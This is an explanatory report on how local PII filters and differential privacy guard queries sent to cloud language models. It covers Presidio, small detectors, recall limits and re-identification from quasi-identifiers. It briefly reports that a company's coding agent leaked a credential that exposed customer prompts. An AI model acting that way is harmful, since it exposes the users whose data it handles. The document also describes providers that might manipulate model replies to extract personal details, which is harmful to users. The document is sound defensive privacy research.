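# Local differential privacy and PII filters for queries sent to an untrusted cloud language model

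## What a cloud provider can learn from a query

A cloud language model runs on a company's servers and responds to text that people send over the internet. Most people use the strongest models this way because those models need far more computing power than a laptop or phone has. The company therefore receives everything a user types or pastes in, which can include symptoms, contracts, and other people's emails.

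A query is all the text a user sends in one turn, including pasted documents. A gatekeeper is a program on the user's device that alters or blocks a query before it leaves. Some gatekeepers are PII filters, which look for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers, and delete it, mask it or reword the text to leave it out. They offer no mathematical guarantee. Other gatekeepers add random noise to the text to satisfy local differential privacy (LDP), a property that limits how strongly the altered text can point to one original over another. In *Guarding Your Conversations*, Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues (2025) built a filter from a small language model on a desktop computer, which reworded health questions before passing them to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

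### The path of a query

The user's device encrypts a query before sending it, so an eavesdropper on the network can't read it. The service's first server decrypts it, and the provider can read the text from then on. The provider's front end checks the account and may scan the text for abuse, then an inference server runs the model and sends back the reply. Copies of the query and reply can end up in logs, in samples that engineers keep for testing, and in training data if the user's settings allow it.

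That first server may not belong to the company that runs the model. Aggregators such as OpenRouter take requests through a single interface and forward them to a pool of inference providers. Every company on the route can read the whole query and reply, according to anoni.net's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Customers may not know the route. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes a router that quietly passed some of its traffic to a marketplace of resellers.

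So a gatekeeper has to read the original query on the device and alter it before sending it on. It can also alter the reply. In *P2Skill* (Ryu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a small local model puts the user's specific details back into the reply once it arrives.

Cryptographic inference and confidential computing are other ways to keep text from a provider. Cryptographic inference runs the model on encrypted data, but Ryu and colleagues note that it requires retrained models and complicated infrastructure. Confidential computing runs the model inside protected hardware, but that protection can fail. NEAR AI, a company that sells confidential computing, acknowledged in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder who broke into one of its servers could have watched live requests there on 8 November 2026, including requests in confidential mode.

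A user could also avoid sending queries by running a model locally. Uzor and colleagues object that small models handle hard questions badly, better ones need expensive hardware, and local models go out of date. The first objection has weakened for everyday questions. Ryu and colleagues found that a small Gemma 4 model on the device matched or beat GPT-4o on about 88% of 600 real user queries, with GPT-4o as the judge. But GPT-4o dates from 2024 and today's best cloud models are much stronger, so this result is little evidence of how local models compare on the queries for which people most want the cloud.

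### Careless, curious and malicious providers

Suppose someone types this into a chatbot:

> I'm Dana Ruiz, 43, the only vet in a town of 4,000 in Vermont. I started isoniazid last month and my liver enzymes have tripled. Should I stop taking it?

Isoniazid is a tuberculosis drug whose best-known danger is liver damage, so the question is serious. What happens to the text afterwards depends a good deal on who holds it.

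A careless provider does not mean to harm Ruiz, but it loses the text it stores or has to keep it longer than it promised. Forced retention occurred in the copyright suit that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to preserve all output log data that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for the deletion. OpenAI normally erases a deleted ChatGPT conversation within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered free and paid consumer accounts, as well as business customers using the programming interface without a zero-data-retention agreement (a promise not to store queries or replies). The obligation ended on 26 September 2025. A month later, OpenAI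 still held some user data from April to September, under restricted access, because the newspaper continued to demand that the company keep it.

A careless provider can also expose queries to thieves. The intruder at NEAR AI downloaded names and email addresses for about 100 users and took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had reached stored conversations in its discontinued Private Chat product. At Together AI, another inference provider, the company's own coding agent published a login credential in a public code repository. An outsider used it to download samples of customer queries that Together had collected in June and July 2026 for software testing (Faisal, 2026, *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts*).

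*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) offers the best evidence so far of how often queries are stolen from providers. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent out about two million queries, each carrying a unique web link and fake login keys. The keys appeared nowhere else, so any use of one proved that somebody had read the query containing it. The team found break-ins at three providers, none of which had noticed. At one of them, The Hacker News reports, the thief took every test request that arrived during a few short windows in late October, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Some of the stolen requests carried the zero-retention flag. OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) reports that the company dropped three providers, withdrew zero-retention status from 125 model endpoints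 (some only as a precaution) and notified the customers who might be affected.

The count of three is a minimum, because the method detects only thieves who try the planted keys or open the planted links. It would miss someone who copied the same traffic for its medical details and used neither.

A curious provider deliberately keeps the text of queries and looks through it. The systems of one Chinese AI lab, which Dragos does not name, opened the links in more than half of the test queries sent to its models, and in about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero retention. An opened link does not prove that a person read anything. MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, said in a notice on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and automatically visited some of them. Apart from those visits, it found no sign in the requests it checked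 that queries or replies had reached outsiders, anoni.net reports. Automatic scanning is a less convincing explanation for another Dragos case, in which somebody posted a query's secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the query was sent. Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened the link within two minutes.

Resellers can also read the queries they handle. On the marketplace that Dragos studied, sellers offered models at the lowest prices, turned on request logging and collected the requests customers sent. One seller, on a home connection in France, took passwords from two queries and manually attempted to log in. The sellers didn't need to break into anything because customers sent their requests directly to them. A reseller interested in health data could search the same logs for drug names.

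A malicious provider reads queries and also shapes its replies to draw out more details. It might tell Ruiz that the answer depends on other diagnoses, alcohol use, and which clinic ordered the blood test. An honest doctor would ask some of the same questions, because whether to stop isoniazid does depend on symptoms such as nausea or jaundice and on what else the patient takes. Ruiz therefore has no reliable way to tell a useful follow-up question from a prying one. A gatekeeper that checks each query separately can let through five harmless-looking answers that together make a full medical history.

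None of the incidents above involved this kind of fishing. In the closest case, Dragos traced a seller that adds about 1,000 hidden tokens (the word fragments that models read) to every query. Whatever those tokens are for, a company that can insert them could also insert an instruction to ask for the user's home town.

### What the text gives away

Ruiz's query contains different kinds of details. A direct identifier, such as a full name, phone number or email address, points to one person by itself. A quasi-identifier, such as age, job or town, is shared by many people but can single out one person when combined with other details. Sensitive content would cause harm or embarrassment if the wrong person connected it to the writer. A test result is sensitive even though it may not help anyone identify the patient.

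| Detail | What it is | Does the answer need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dana Ruiz | direct identifier | no |
| 43 | quasi-identifier | partly: the risk to the liver rises with age, but "in my forties" would do |
| the only vet | quasi-identifier | no |
| a town of 4,000 in Vermont | quasi-identifier | no |
| isoniazid, started last month | sensitive content | yes |
| liver enzymes have tripled | sensitive content | yes |

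The last row allows very little error, because standard clinical advice is to stop the drug once liver enzymes pass about three times the upper limit of normal in a patient with symptoms, or five times in a patient without. A gatekeeper that changed "tripled" to "doubled" could change the right answer, and Ruiz could not tell from the reply that this had happened.

The example is easy in one respect, because few of the details that identify Ruiz are needed to answer the query. In many other queries, some details both help identify the person and are needed for the answer. Someone who asks which state rules apply to a veterinary practice in Vermont has to mention both the job and the state, and a sufficiently rare disease is both sensitive content and a quasi-identifier.

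The term "PII" blurs these distinctions, and researchers define it differently. Uzor and colleagues gave their gatekeeper two instructions, the longer of which included details that could identify someone in combination. In one of their two test sets, Ryu and colleagues counted only 87 names and last-four card digits as identifiers. A filter could get a perfect score on that set and still send "the only vet in a town of 4,000 in Vermont" to the cloud.

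The difference has already come up in the newspapers' suit against OpenAI, where the company fought a discovery order to hand over 20 million "de-identified" user conversations, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* reported. If such a collection included a query like this one with only the name removed, a reader with a list of Vermont vets would have a good chance of working out who wrote it.

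### Who wrote it, and what it reveals about them

Identity disclosure means working out who wrote a text, while attribute disclosure means learning a new fact about someone whose identity is already known. People tend to conflate the two when they talk about anonymising a query, which is a mistake when the user has an account.

If Ruiz is logged in, the provider has an account name, probably an email address and a payment card, and the device's network address. The NEAR AI theft, for example, exposed names, email addresses, and for some accounts the subscription plan and balance. Deleting "Dana Ruiz" from the text hides almost nothing from the provider, which still learns that this customer takes isoniazid and has a liver problem, presumably the fact Ruiz most wants to keep private. The account also links each query to earlier ones, so small disclosures add up to a profile over months. Rewriting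 the question in the third person ("a patient in their forties started isoniazid") creates some doubt about whether the customer is the patient, but not much if the customer keeps asking about the same liver problem.

Removing names is still worth doing. Queries often mention other people. If Ruiz pastes in an email from a client or a sister, that person may have no account with the provider and may never have agreed to anything, and the name in the text may be all that identifies them. Logs can also be exposed without the customer records. A thief who gets a folder of test samples but not the customer database can identify people only from the text, as can an employee who has access to the logs but not the billing records. An inference provider that sits behind an aggregator may know only the aggregator as its customer, in which case it doesn't know who Ruiz is unless the query includes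 a name.

How much a filter protects the user therefore depends on who reads the query. It can help a lot against a thief with a stray log file but hardly at all against the company that runs the account, unless it also alters the drug and the test result, which the model needs to answer the query.

### Two tests for a gatekeeper

To be useful, a filter has to protect the user's privacy while preserving the quality of the cloud model's answers. Meeting only one of these requirements is trivial, since the filter could send a blank query for perfect privacy or the original query for full answer quality.

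One question is whether there is a bound on what the altered query reveals, and whether that bound holds against any attacker, including one who knows the town or has better software ten years from now. Ryu and colleagues measure the share of listed identifiers that reach the cloud word for word, and they also have a language model judge what leaked. These measurements show how a filter did on those queries, but they don't limit what it will miss in the next one. LDP does set a limit in advance. Edemacu and Wu (2024), in *Privacy Preserving Prompt Engineering*, stress that it needs no trusted party to hold the raw data and that it covers every pair of possible inputs, however different. Covering every pair is also likely to make the altered queries much less useful, since a query about isoniazid and a query about tax returns have to look alike.

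The other test is whether the answer is still good after filtering. Uzor and colleagues scored how close in meaning the reply to the filtered query was to the reply to the original. Ryu and colleagues had a language model judge whether the filtered query's reply was worse. The second approach is closer to what a user cares about, because two replies to Ruiz could agree in nearly every sentence but differ on whether to take tomorrow's pill.

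## How a local PII filter works and what it misses

Presidio, an open-source toolkit that Microsoft developed, filters PII with two programs, an analyzer that finds personal details and an anonymizer that replaces them. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2025) reports using it alongside language models at companies with strict data-sharing rules, and warns that it can miss or misidentify details.

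### How Presidio finds personal details

The analyzer passes the text to a set of recognisers, each looking for one or a few kinds of detail. The simplest use regular expressions, which are patterns such as "three digits, a hyphen, two digits, a hyphen, four digits" for a US Social Security number. Many ordinary numbers have the same format as an identifier, so Presidio adds a second check where it can. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, the credit card recogniser looks for 12 to 19 digits and then computes a checksum.

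Presidio checks possible card numbers against the Luhn rule. The check doubles every second digit, counting from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. Changing its last digit to 2 gives 31, so Presidio discards the match. The check keeps the filter from deleting many order numbers, although a random string of digits still passes one time in ten. If a user mistypes one digit of a card number, the filter also misses it, and the other fifteen digits go to the cloud.

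Presidio has no such check for Social Security numbers and US driving licences, so it relies on the pattern and the surrounding words. It gives each match a confidence score and raises the score if a related word such as "licence" appears nearby. By default it compares the dictionary forms of single words, according to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer*, so "licences" counts as "licence" but a two-word clue does not raise the score.

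Names and places don't follow a fixed pattern, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a model labels spans of text as a person, a place and so on. The model has learned from annotated text to use cues such as the surrounding words and capital letters. Presidio's default model comes from spaCy, a free language-processing library. For each detail that any recogniser finds, the analyzer reports the type, start and end positions, and score.

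### Replacing the details and putting them back

The anonymizer can then delete the marked spans, scramble them or replace them with placeholders. tau-eval's *Source code for tau_eval.models.presidio* adapts one of Presidio's samples to produce numbered placeholders such as PERSON_0, with a table that links each one to the original. Numbering helps the cloud model track several people in a text, because every mention of the same person gets the same placeholder.

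Some filters use invented values instead, replacing Dana Ruiz with Maria Cole, for example. The query then reads naturally, and if the filter misses one real name among several false ones, a reader can't easily tell which is real. But the invented values must be consistent and of the right type, which Presidio's anonymizer does not ensure by itself, according to *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026). That paper uses small models on the device to invent the values, but such models tend to copy the sample values in their instructions. Invented values can also mislead the cloud model. If a filter changes Vermont to Ohio in a question about state licensing rules, the user gets a confident answer about Ohio's rules.

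When the reply arrives, the program on the device looks up each placeholder in its table and restores the original. Microsoft notes that anyone who has the linking key can reverse this kind of replacement, so the table has to stay on the device. Restoration works well for a letter that begins "Dear PERSON_0", but it can fail if the cloud model writes "Person 0" or shortens Maria Cole to "Ms Cole".

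If every recogniser works as Microsoft describes it, Ruiz's query leaves the device like this:

> I'm PERSON_0, 43, the only vet in a town of 4,000 in LOCATION_0. I started isoniazid DATE_TIME_0 and my liver enzymes have tripled. Should I stop taking it?

Presidio removes the name and the state but leaves the age, job, size of town, drug and test result, because its standard list of entities includes none of them. The list omits them because Microsoft defines an entity as text that "can be used to directly identify an individual", and quasi-identifiers mostly fall outside that definition.

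The filter has also removed "last month", because its date category includes relative dates. A doctor would want that detail, because liver damage from isoniazid usually occurs within the first few months of treatment. Restoring the words in the reply doesn't help, since the cloud model has already given its advice without them. Ruiz could switch off the date category, but then the filter would let through a date of birth in the next query.

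### Having a small model rewrite the query

The other common design uses only a small language model on the device, instructed to reword the query without personal details. The model can handle details that no recogniser covers, for example by changing "the only vet in a town of 4,000" to "a vet" or leaving the phrase out. But it can also change any other word in the query, including "tripled", whereas Presidio leaves everything outside the marked spans as the user typed it.

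Uzor and colleagues tested this design with two gatekeepers in front of GPT-4o. They chose Microsoft's Phi-3.5 (a 2.2-gigabyte download) for users with modest computers and Google's Gemma 2 (5.4 gigabytes) for users with better ones. They ran both on the same desktop with a powerful 24-gigabyte graphics card, so the measured delays are a poor guide to delays on an ordinary laptop.

The generic instruction asked the model to remove PII and keep the meaning. The detailed one gave examples, such as names and driving licence numbers. Only its clause on identifying combinations clearly covers Ruiz's job and town. In early trials the models padded the queries and sometimes added new details, so the researchers told them to return only the refined query.

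For the main test, the team took 120 questions from two collections of real health questions, one of them from the telehealth service HealthTap. They picked 30 from each of four length bands, from 25–40 tokens up to 200–320. Because the questions contained little personal information, the researchers added some by hand to fit the context. They then compared the two versions of each query with each other, and did the same with GPT-4o's two replies, by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating the lists' cosine similarity, a score on which 1 means identical and −1 means opposite.

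Gemma 2 preserved more of the query's meaning than Phi-3.5 at every length, though the gap narrowed in the final replies. Similarity between the original and rewritten queries rose with length, perhaps because a name makes up a smaller part of a long text. Going through a gatekeeper always took longer than asking GPT-4o directly, by a few seconds at most. Phi-3.5 was slightly faster with the generic instruction and Gemma 2 with the detailed one, but the researchers thought this difference was probably noise.

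A gatekeeper that did nothing would get a perfect similarity score of 1, so a high score is good only if the personal details have also been removed. The team did not measure that in this test. They said they lacked a suitable objective measure of privacy, but they had inserted the identifiers themselves, so they could at least have counted how many remained.

They relied on a user study with 39 students and staff at their university to assess privacy. Each participant typed three health questions for each gatekeeper, using fictitious private details, and rated the result after every question, for a total of 234 ratings. Participants strongly agreed that the rewritten query removed their private information and kept the question's meaning, and that the final reply showed an understanding of the question. They were slightly less happy with the delay, though most found it acceptable.

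The participants could see whether the details they had planted were gone, but they couldn't judge whether a stranger could work out who wrote the query from the remaining text. The researchers didn't have anyone try, and because the private details were fictitious, an attacker couldn't have used them to find a real person. The study is decent evidence that people would tolerate a gatekeeper that rewrites their queries, but it provides almost no evidence of how well one protects users.

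Both designs usually treat each query separately. *CAMP* (2026) puts Presidio in this group along with PAPILLON, which places a local model in front of a remote one. Neither tracks how details accumulate across turns.

### Misses and false alarms

A filter can miss a personal detail and leave it readable in the query, or raise a false alarm and remove something harmless, which may be what the user was asking about. Researchers measure misses by recall, the share of personal details that the filter catches, and false alarms by precision, the share of its catches that are personal. Microsoft acknowledges that every detector involves a trade-off between the two errors.

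False alarms can be very common in mathematical text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,000 online tutoring sessions from which a US company had already removed personal details using Presidio and its own rules. The researchers no longer had the original text, so they used a language model to judge each deletion from its context. They first checked and corrected the model's work on a sample of 100 sessions. Of the 4,648 messages with deletions, 65% had lost something that wasn't personal. More than 99% of the supposed driving licence numbers were false alarms. In one message, the filter had apparently mistaken the decimals of 9351 ÷ 7 for a licence number.

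The same filter missed 159 names, and small differences in typing could cause a miss. It caught "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia", and it caught "Hi Alex" only when a comma followed. Many people type to chatbots without capitals or punctuation.

Zhou and colleagues then filled the gaps with invented but plausible text to make a public test set, MathEd-PII, and ran Presidio's standard recognisers on it with a few additions. Presidio caught 74.7% of the PII (its recall), but only 25.4% of its detections were correct (its precision). It wrongly labelled 3,386 items as dates. In passages dense with mathematics, precision fell to 14.2%. If a student used this filter when asking a cloud model to check some long division, it might well remove the numbers from the question.

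Large language models raised far fewer false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro, when told which passages were mathematical, reached 88.8% precision and mistook only 16 items for dates. Its recall was 76.4%, close to Presidio's. The comparison may favor it, since a language model also helped to write the answer key. Gemini 3 Pro can't serve as the local filter, because it runs in the cloud and the user would have to send it the unfiltered query.

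A filter can correctly detect a personal detail and still damage the question by deleting it, as when it removes the state from a question about state licensing rules. *PII-Bench* (Shen, 2026) found that current models detect personal details adequately but have much more trouble deciding which ones a question needs. They had the most trouble when the text involved several people, as in a pasted email thread.

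### Small detectors released in 2026

Several newer detectors are small enough to run on a user's device. OpenAI's Privacy Filter has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million of them for each token, and it runs on a laptop or in a web browser. It marks eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter caught 98% of the personal tokens in PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six languages.

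The filter scored much lower on SPY, a set of synthetic medical and legal questions that looks more like what people send to a chatbot, with a recall of 79.5%. Part of the gap comes from SPY's unusual account numbers, and the filter's low precision there comes partly from a labelling rule that counts only details about the person asking. Further training on a tenth of SPY's training examples raised recall to 96%, but few people at home have the hundreds of labelled queries needed to do this.

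The detector also depends heavily on explicit clues. In another test, de Bourcy and colleagues wrote short sentences in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the personal detail, after it or not at all. Recall was 86.3% with the clue first, 70.5% with it last and 58.4% without it. For phone numbers, recall fell from 91.9% to 31.8% without the clue. This matters for pasted text because an email signature often gives a phone number without introducing it.

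Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the detector on 32 test sets and required it to mark the exact start and end of each detail. The detector beat Presidio on every set built around personal information. It did worst on names and addresses, with an average F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) of 0.40 for names and 0.49 for addresses, against 0.78 for email addresses. The low score for names matters because they are the detail most users would expect a privacy tool to catch.

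| Detector | Test text | Recall | Precision | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | synthetic text in six languages | 98.0% of tokens | 94.0% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | synthetic medical and legal questions | 79.5% of tokens | 41.4% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | synthetic medical questions | 81.8% of exact spans | 32.4% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | 100 texts built from seven templates | 62.7% | 61.9% | *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* |
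| Presidio | mathematics tutoring | 74.7% | 25.4% | Zhou and colleagues |

Other small detectors cover different types of personal detail. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) describes one that distinguishes 42 types and had the best F1 of five systems on SPY. In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) built a model with only 141 million parameters. Because false alarms matter in daily use, they set its thresholds so that each category raised a false alarm in at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations. At those settings it caught 99.9% of the email addresses and 90.4% of the phone numbers in a separate synthetic test set. However, it detects only 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as phone, passport and card numbers, so it would miss a name like "Dana Ruiz".

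Hsu and Berlin's work also shows that measured recall depends heavily on the labels. On the same output, the model's recall for Social Security numbers was 92.3% against labels they had a language model produce, but 23.7% against the test set's original labels. The original labels included many bare codes, such as the one in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which was labeled a passport number. The new labels required some sign in the text of what the code was. Two other language models agreed with the new labels in about 70% of a sample of disputed cases. But a user's real passport number is just as exposed when the word "passport" doesn't appear beside it.

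### Why high recall is not a bound

Even with the best recall in the table, a long query carries considerable risk. Suppose a filter catches each identifier with probability r, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one of n identifiers is then 1 − rⁿ. A pasted email thread can easily contain 20 names, addresses and phone numbers. With 98% recall, the chance of exposing at least one of them is 33%. With 79.5% recall, it is 99%, and it is still 68% for a query with only five identifiers. To reduce the risk for 20 identifiers to 1%, the filter would need 99.95% recall.

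The calculation is simplified in two ways. First, the 98% figure counts tokens, and a filter that catches two of the three tokens in a surname may still reveal the name. Second, misses tend to cluster, so a filter that overlooks "olivia" once will probably overlook it throughout the thread. For the same average recall, the expected number of misses among 20 identifiers is still 0.4, but clustering makes a fully clean query more likely and exposes more when the filter fails.

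Recall is also an average over the people and texts in a test set. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that their detector may miss uncommon names and regional naming conventions, so some users will get less protection than the reported recall suggests in every query they send. They state that the tool does not guarantee anonymity, and Microsoft's *Presidio* carries a similar warning.

Recall also doesn't cover details left unlabelled in the test data. In a test of direct identifiers, these would include Ruiz's age, job and town.

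## How quasi-identifiers lead back to a person after filtering

Without the name, Ruiz's query still describes a 43-year-old who is the only vet in a town of 4,000. The risk of identifying Ruiz depends on how many other people fit that description. Statisticians and privacy researchers were counting how many people share a given description long before language models existed.

### Counting the people who fit

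Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, used summaries of the 1990 US census to estimate that 87% of the population had a unique combination of five-digit ZIP code (a postal area), gender and full date of birth. With the town in place of the ZIP code, the estimate was 53%, and with the county it was 18%. The figures are high because there are far more possible combinations than people. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, two genders, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays over 100 years make 365,000 combinations, and the city had only 54,805 registered voters.

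Sweeney's 87% figure is probably too high. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the calculation and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Sweeney's paper gives too little detail about its method for Golle to explain the gap with certainty, but Golle suspected that the 1990 census had not broken down ages finely enough by ZIP code. Golle describes the method behind the 63% fully, so it is the safer figure to quote.

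Most of the risk comes from the exact birthday. Golle found that the share of unique people drops from 63% to 0.2% when the date of birth is reduced to the year. The typical American under 50 belongs to a group of about 200 people with the same ZIP code, gender and birth year. If their birthdays fall at random over 365 days, the chance that no one else in the group shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)¹⁹⁹, or 58%. A gatekeeper that changes a date of birth to an age therefore removes a lot of risk and has very little effect on most questions.

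An age is much more likely to identify someone in a small group. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), 44% of Americans are the only person of their sex and age in their census block, the smallest area for which the census publishes counts. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the figure is over 95%. A description such as "the only vet in a town of 4,000" likewise leaves few possible people.

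Sweeney (2002), in *k-Anonymity*, shows that such a match can expose medical records. A Massachusetts agency had given researchers the records of about 135,000 state employees and their relatives, without names. Sweeney bought the Cambridge voter list for $20. Six people on it had Governor William Weld's birth date. Three were men, and Weld was the only one of the three who lived in his ZIP code, so his birth date, sex and ZIP code were enough to identify his medical records.

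A match like this can be wrong, because a resident who isn't registered to vote could share the same details. *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2019) puts the chance that Sweeney correctly identified Weld at 77%. If the records had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.

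Sweeney's remedy is k-anonymity, which requires every combination of quasi-identifiers in a published table to appear in at least k rows. The data holder makes values less precise to achieve this, for example by reducing a birth date to a year or hiding the last digit of a ZIP code. This limits identity disclosure but not attribute disclosure. In Sweeney's example, with k = 2, the table includes two Black women born in 1965 in the same area, and both have hypertension. Anyone who knows that a neighbour is one of them learns her diagnosis without working out which row is hers.

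A gatekeeper can't apply k-anonymity directly, because it has one query and no table. It would have to count the people in the outside world who fit the text. Sweeney calls this variant k-map and considers it extremely difficult for a data holder to check. Sweeney's model also assumes that the data holder knows which columns are quasi-identifiers. That is reasonable for a hospital database, but in free text almost any phrase can be a quasi-identifier.

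A rough count for Ruiz is still possible. Assume that Vermont has 12 towns of about 4,000 people and the whole country has 1,200, that a third of such towns have exactly one vet, and that vets' ages spread evenly over 40 years. The number of people who fit, including Ruiz, is then:

| What the query says | With "Vermont" | Without "Vermont" |
|---|---|---|
| the only vet in a town of 4,000 | 4 | 400 |
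| the same, "in my forties" | about 2 | about 100 |
| the same, aged 43 | 1 | about 11 |

The town counts are guesses, but the conclusion for Vermont doesn't depend much on them. Even with three times as many towns, the chance that at least one other vet fits would be only about one in four.

Presidio's placeholder for Vermont therefore raises the number of candidates from one to about 11. Changing "43" to "in my forties" as well would raise it to about 100, but Presidio doesn't alter ages. Eleven is still a small number, and learning the writer's gender could roughly halve it. The provider can usually tell the state from the device's network address, and a thief with only the text might find an earlier query that complains about mud season, which points to northern New England.

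### Measuring the risk that remains

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) made this kind of count for filtered text. They started from US census survey records with nine quasi-identifiers: state, gender, date of birth, race, marital status, education, employment status, occupation and citizenship. For each of 100 people, they picked five of the nine, invented a direct identifier such as a phone number or street address, and had GPT-4.1 write a text based on these details. The texts were transcripts of medical appointments, meetings and chatbot conversations.

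The details appear in three versions. The first states them plainly. The second uses slang, unusual formatting or partial masking. The third only implies them, and it leaves out the direct identifier because people don't hint at their phone numbers.

GPT-4.1 also played the attacker. It read each filtered text and guessed the details that the original had contained. If it recovered the direct identifier, the researchers set the risk to 1. If not, they took the quasi-identifiers it had guessed correctly and used Rocher and colleagues' formula for the chance that a match on those details is the right person. It simplifies to

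κ = (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ) / (np)

where n is the population and p is the probability that a random person has all of those details. The product np is the number of people one would expect to fit. If np is far below 1, κ is close to 1. If np is 10, κ is about 0.1. For Weld, np was about 0.54, which gives the 77%.

Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if the risk was above 20%, meaning that fewer than five people fit the description. By that standard, Ruiz is re-identified if the query mentions Vermont but protected if it doesn't, even though an attacker would then have only 11 vets to check. The researchers acknowledge that this threshold is lenient and that some guidelines for sharing personal data set the limit at 5%.

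| Filter | Where it runs | Plainly stated | Oddly written | Implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | device | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Anthropic's instruction | device | 37% | 72% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Rescriber's instruction | device | 36% | 63% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1, Anthropic's instruction | cloud | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Azure | cloud | 22% | 33% | 21% |

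Llama 3.1 8B is a Meta model small enough to run on a good laptop. Krčo and colleagues gave it a general redaction instruction published by Anthropic and a more detailed one from Rescriber, a privacy tool for chatbot users. Neither instruction made it much safer than Presidio on plainly stated details. GPT-4.1 and Azure, Microsoft's commercial detector, had the lowest rates, but both run in the cloud and so can't serve as local filters. Azure also deleted a lot of harmless text.

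When personal details were stated plainly, the filters usually caught the phone number or address, and most of the remaining risk came from quasi-identifiers. When the details were written oddly, Presidio mostly failed on the direct identifiers. In a separate test without any direct identifiers, Presidio's re-identification rate rose to 60% as the researchers added more quasi-identifiers. Presidio also did much worse outside English. On a subset of 50 people, its rate was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 24% and 26% across the three languages.

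The column for implied details is harder to interpret. The attacker could identify only 32% of people from the unfiltered text, so filters had little room to lower that rate. After filtering with the UniNER detector, the attacker identified 37%, more than with no filter. With 100 people, differences of this size can easily be due to chance, as can some of Llama's apparent lead over Presidio.

These rates don't apply to an average user. To stress-test the filters, Krčo and colleagues selected people whose five quasi-identifiers alone gave at least a 90% chance of a correct match, so the 100% for unfiltered text is a result of that selection. Many of the texts also give a full date of birth, which few people tell a chatbot. The 41% for Presidio is best read as its failure rate for people who can be singled out by a few details. Ruiz is one of them, but someone in a large city who asks about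 tax software may not be.

The scoring also favours the attacker, because it keeps only the correct guesses. A real attacker who guessed the right job but the wrong state wouldn't know which guess to drop, and might search for somebody who doesn't exist. On the other hand, GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and had no web search. The researchers tried newer GPT models, but GPT-5, for example, often refused to guess.

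### Rewriting until a model stops guessing

Staab and colleagues proposed a filter in 2025 that tests its own output. One language model tries to infer personal attributes from the text, and another rewrites the text to remove the clues the first one used. They repeat this until the inferences fail or they reach a set number of rounds. With Ruiz's query, the first model might infer the job from "the only vet", and the second might change the phrase to "I work with animals". The first would then check whether it can still infer the job from the rest of the query.

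Krčo and colleagues ran this iterative anonymiser with GPT-4.1 in both roles. When they gave it the names of all 15 kinds of identifier in the benchmark, the re-identification rate was 2% for plainly stated details and 18% each for oddly written and implied ones. Every other filter they tested had a much higher rate on the texts with plainly stated details.

The 2% may make the method look better than it is, because the filter kept rewriting until GPT-4.1's attack failed, and GPT-4.1 was also the attacker used to grade the result. An attack with another model might succeed using clues that GPT-4.1 missed.

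The method also depends on a complete list of what to hide. With a random five of the 15 kinds, the rate for plainly stated details rose from 2% to 44%. With the list of entities that Presidio looks for, the rate was 56%, worse than Presidio's own 41%, even though the method needs several calls to a large model. Adding ten irrelevant attributes to the complete list raised the rate only to 8%. A list that is too long therefore seems safer than one that is too short, although it also makes the model more likely to reword the question.

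Nobody can list every quasi-identifier that people might type into a chatbot, so Sweeney's assumption that a data holder could list them fails here. A list of demographic attributes would include Ruiz's job and location, but it might not include the fact that Ruiz is the only person in town who does that job.

### Putting names to real interviews and accounts

Krčo and colleagues calculated a probability but did not search for anyone. Other researchers have had language models search the web for the person behind a text. The model reads the text, runs its own searches, compares the results and proposes a name.

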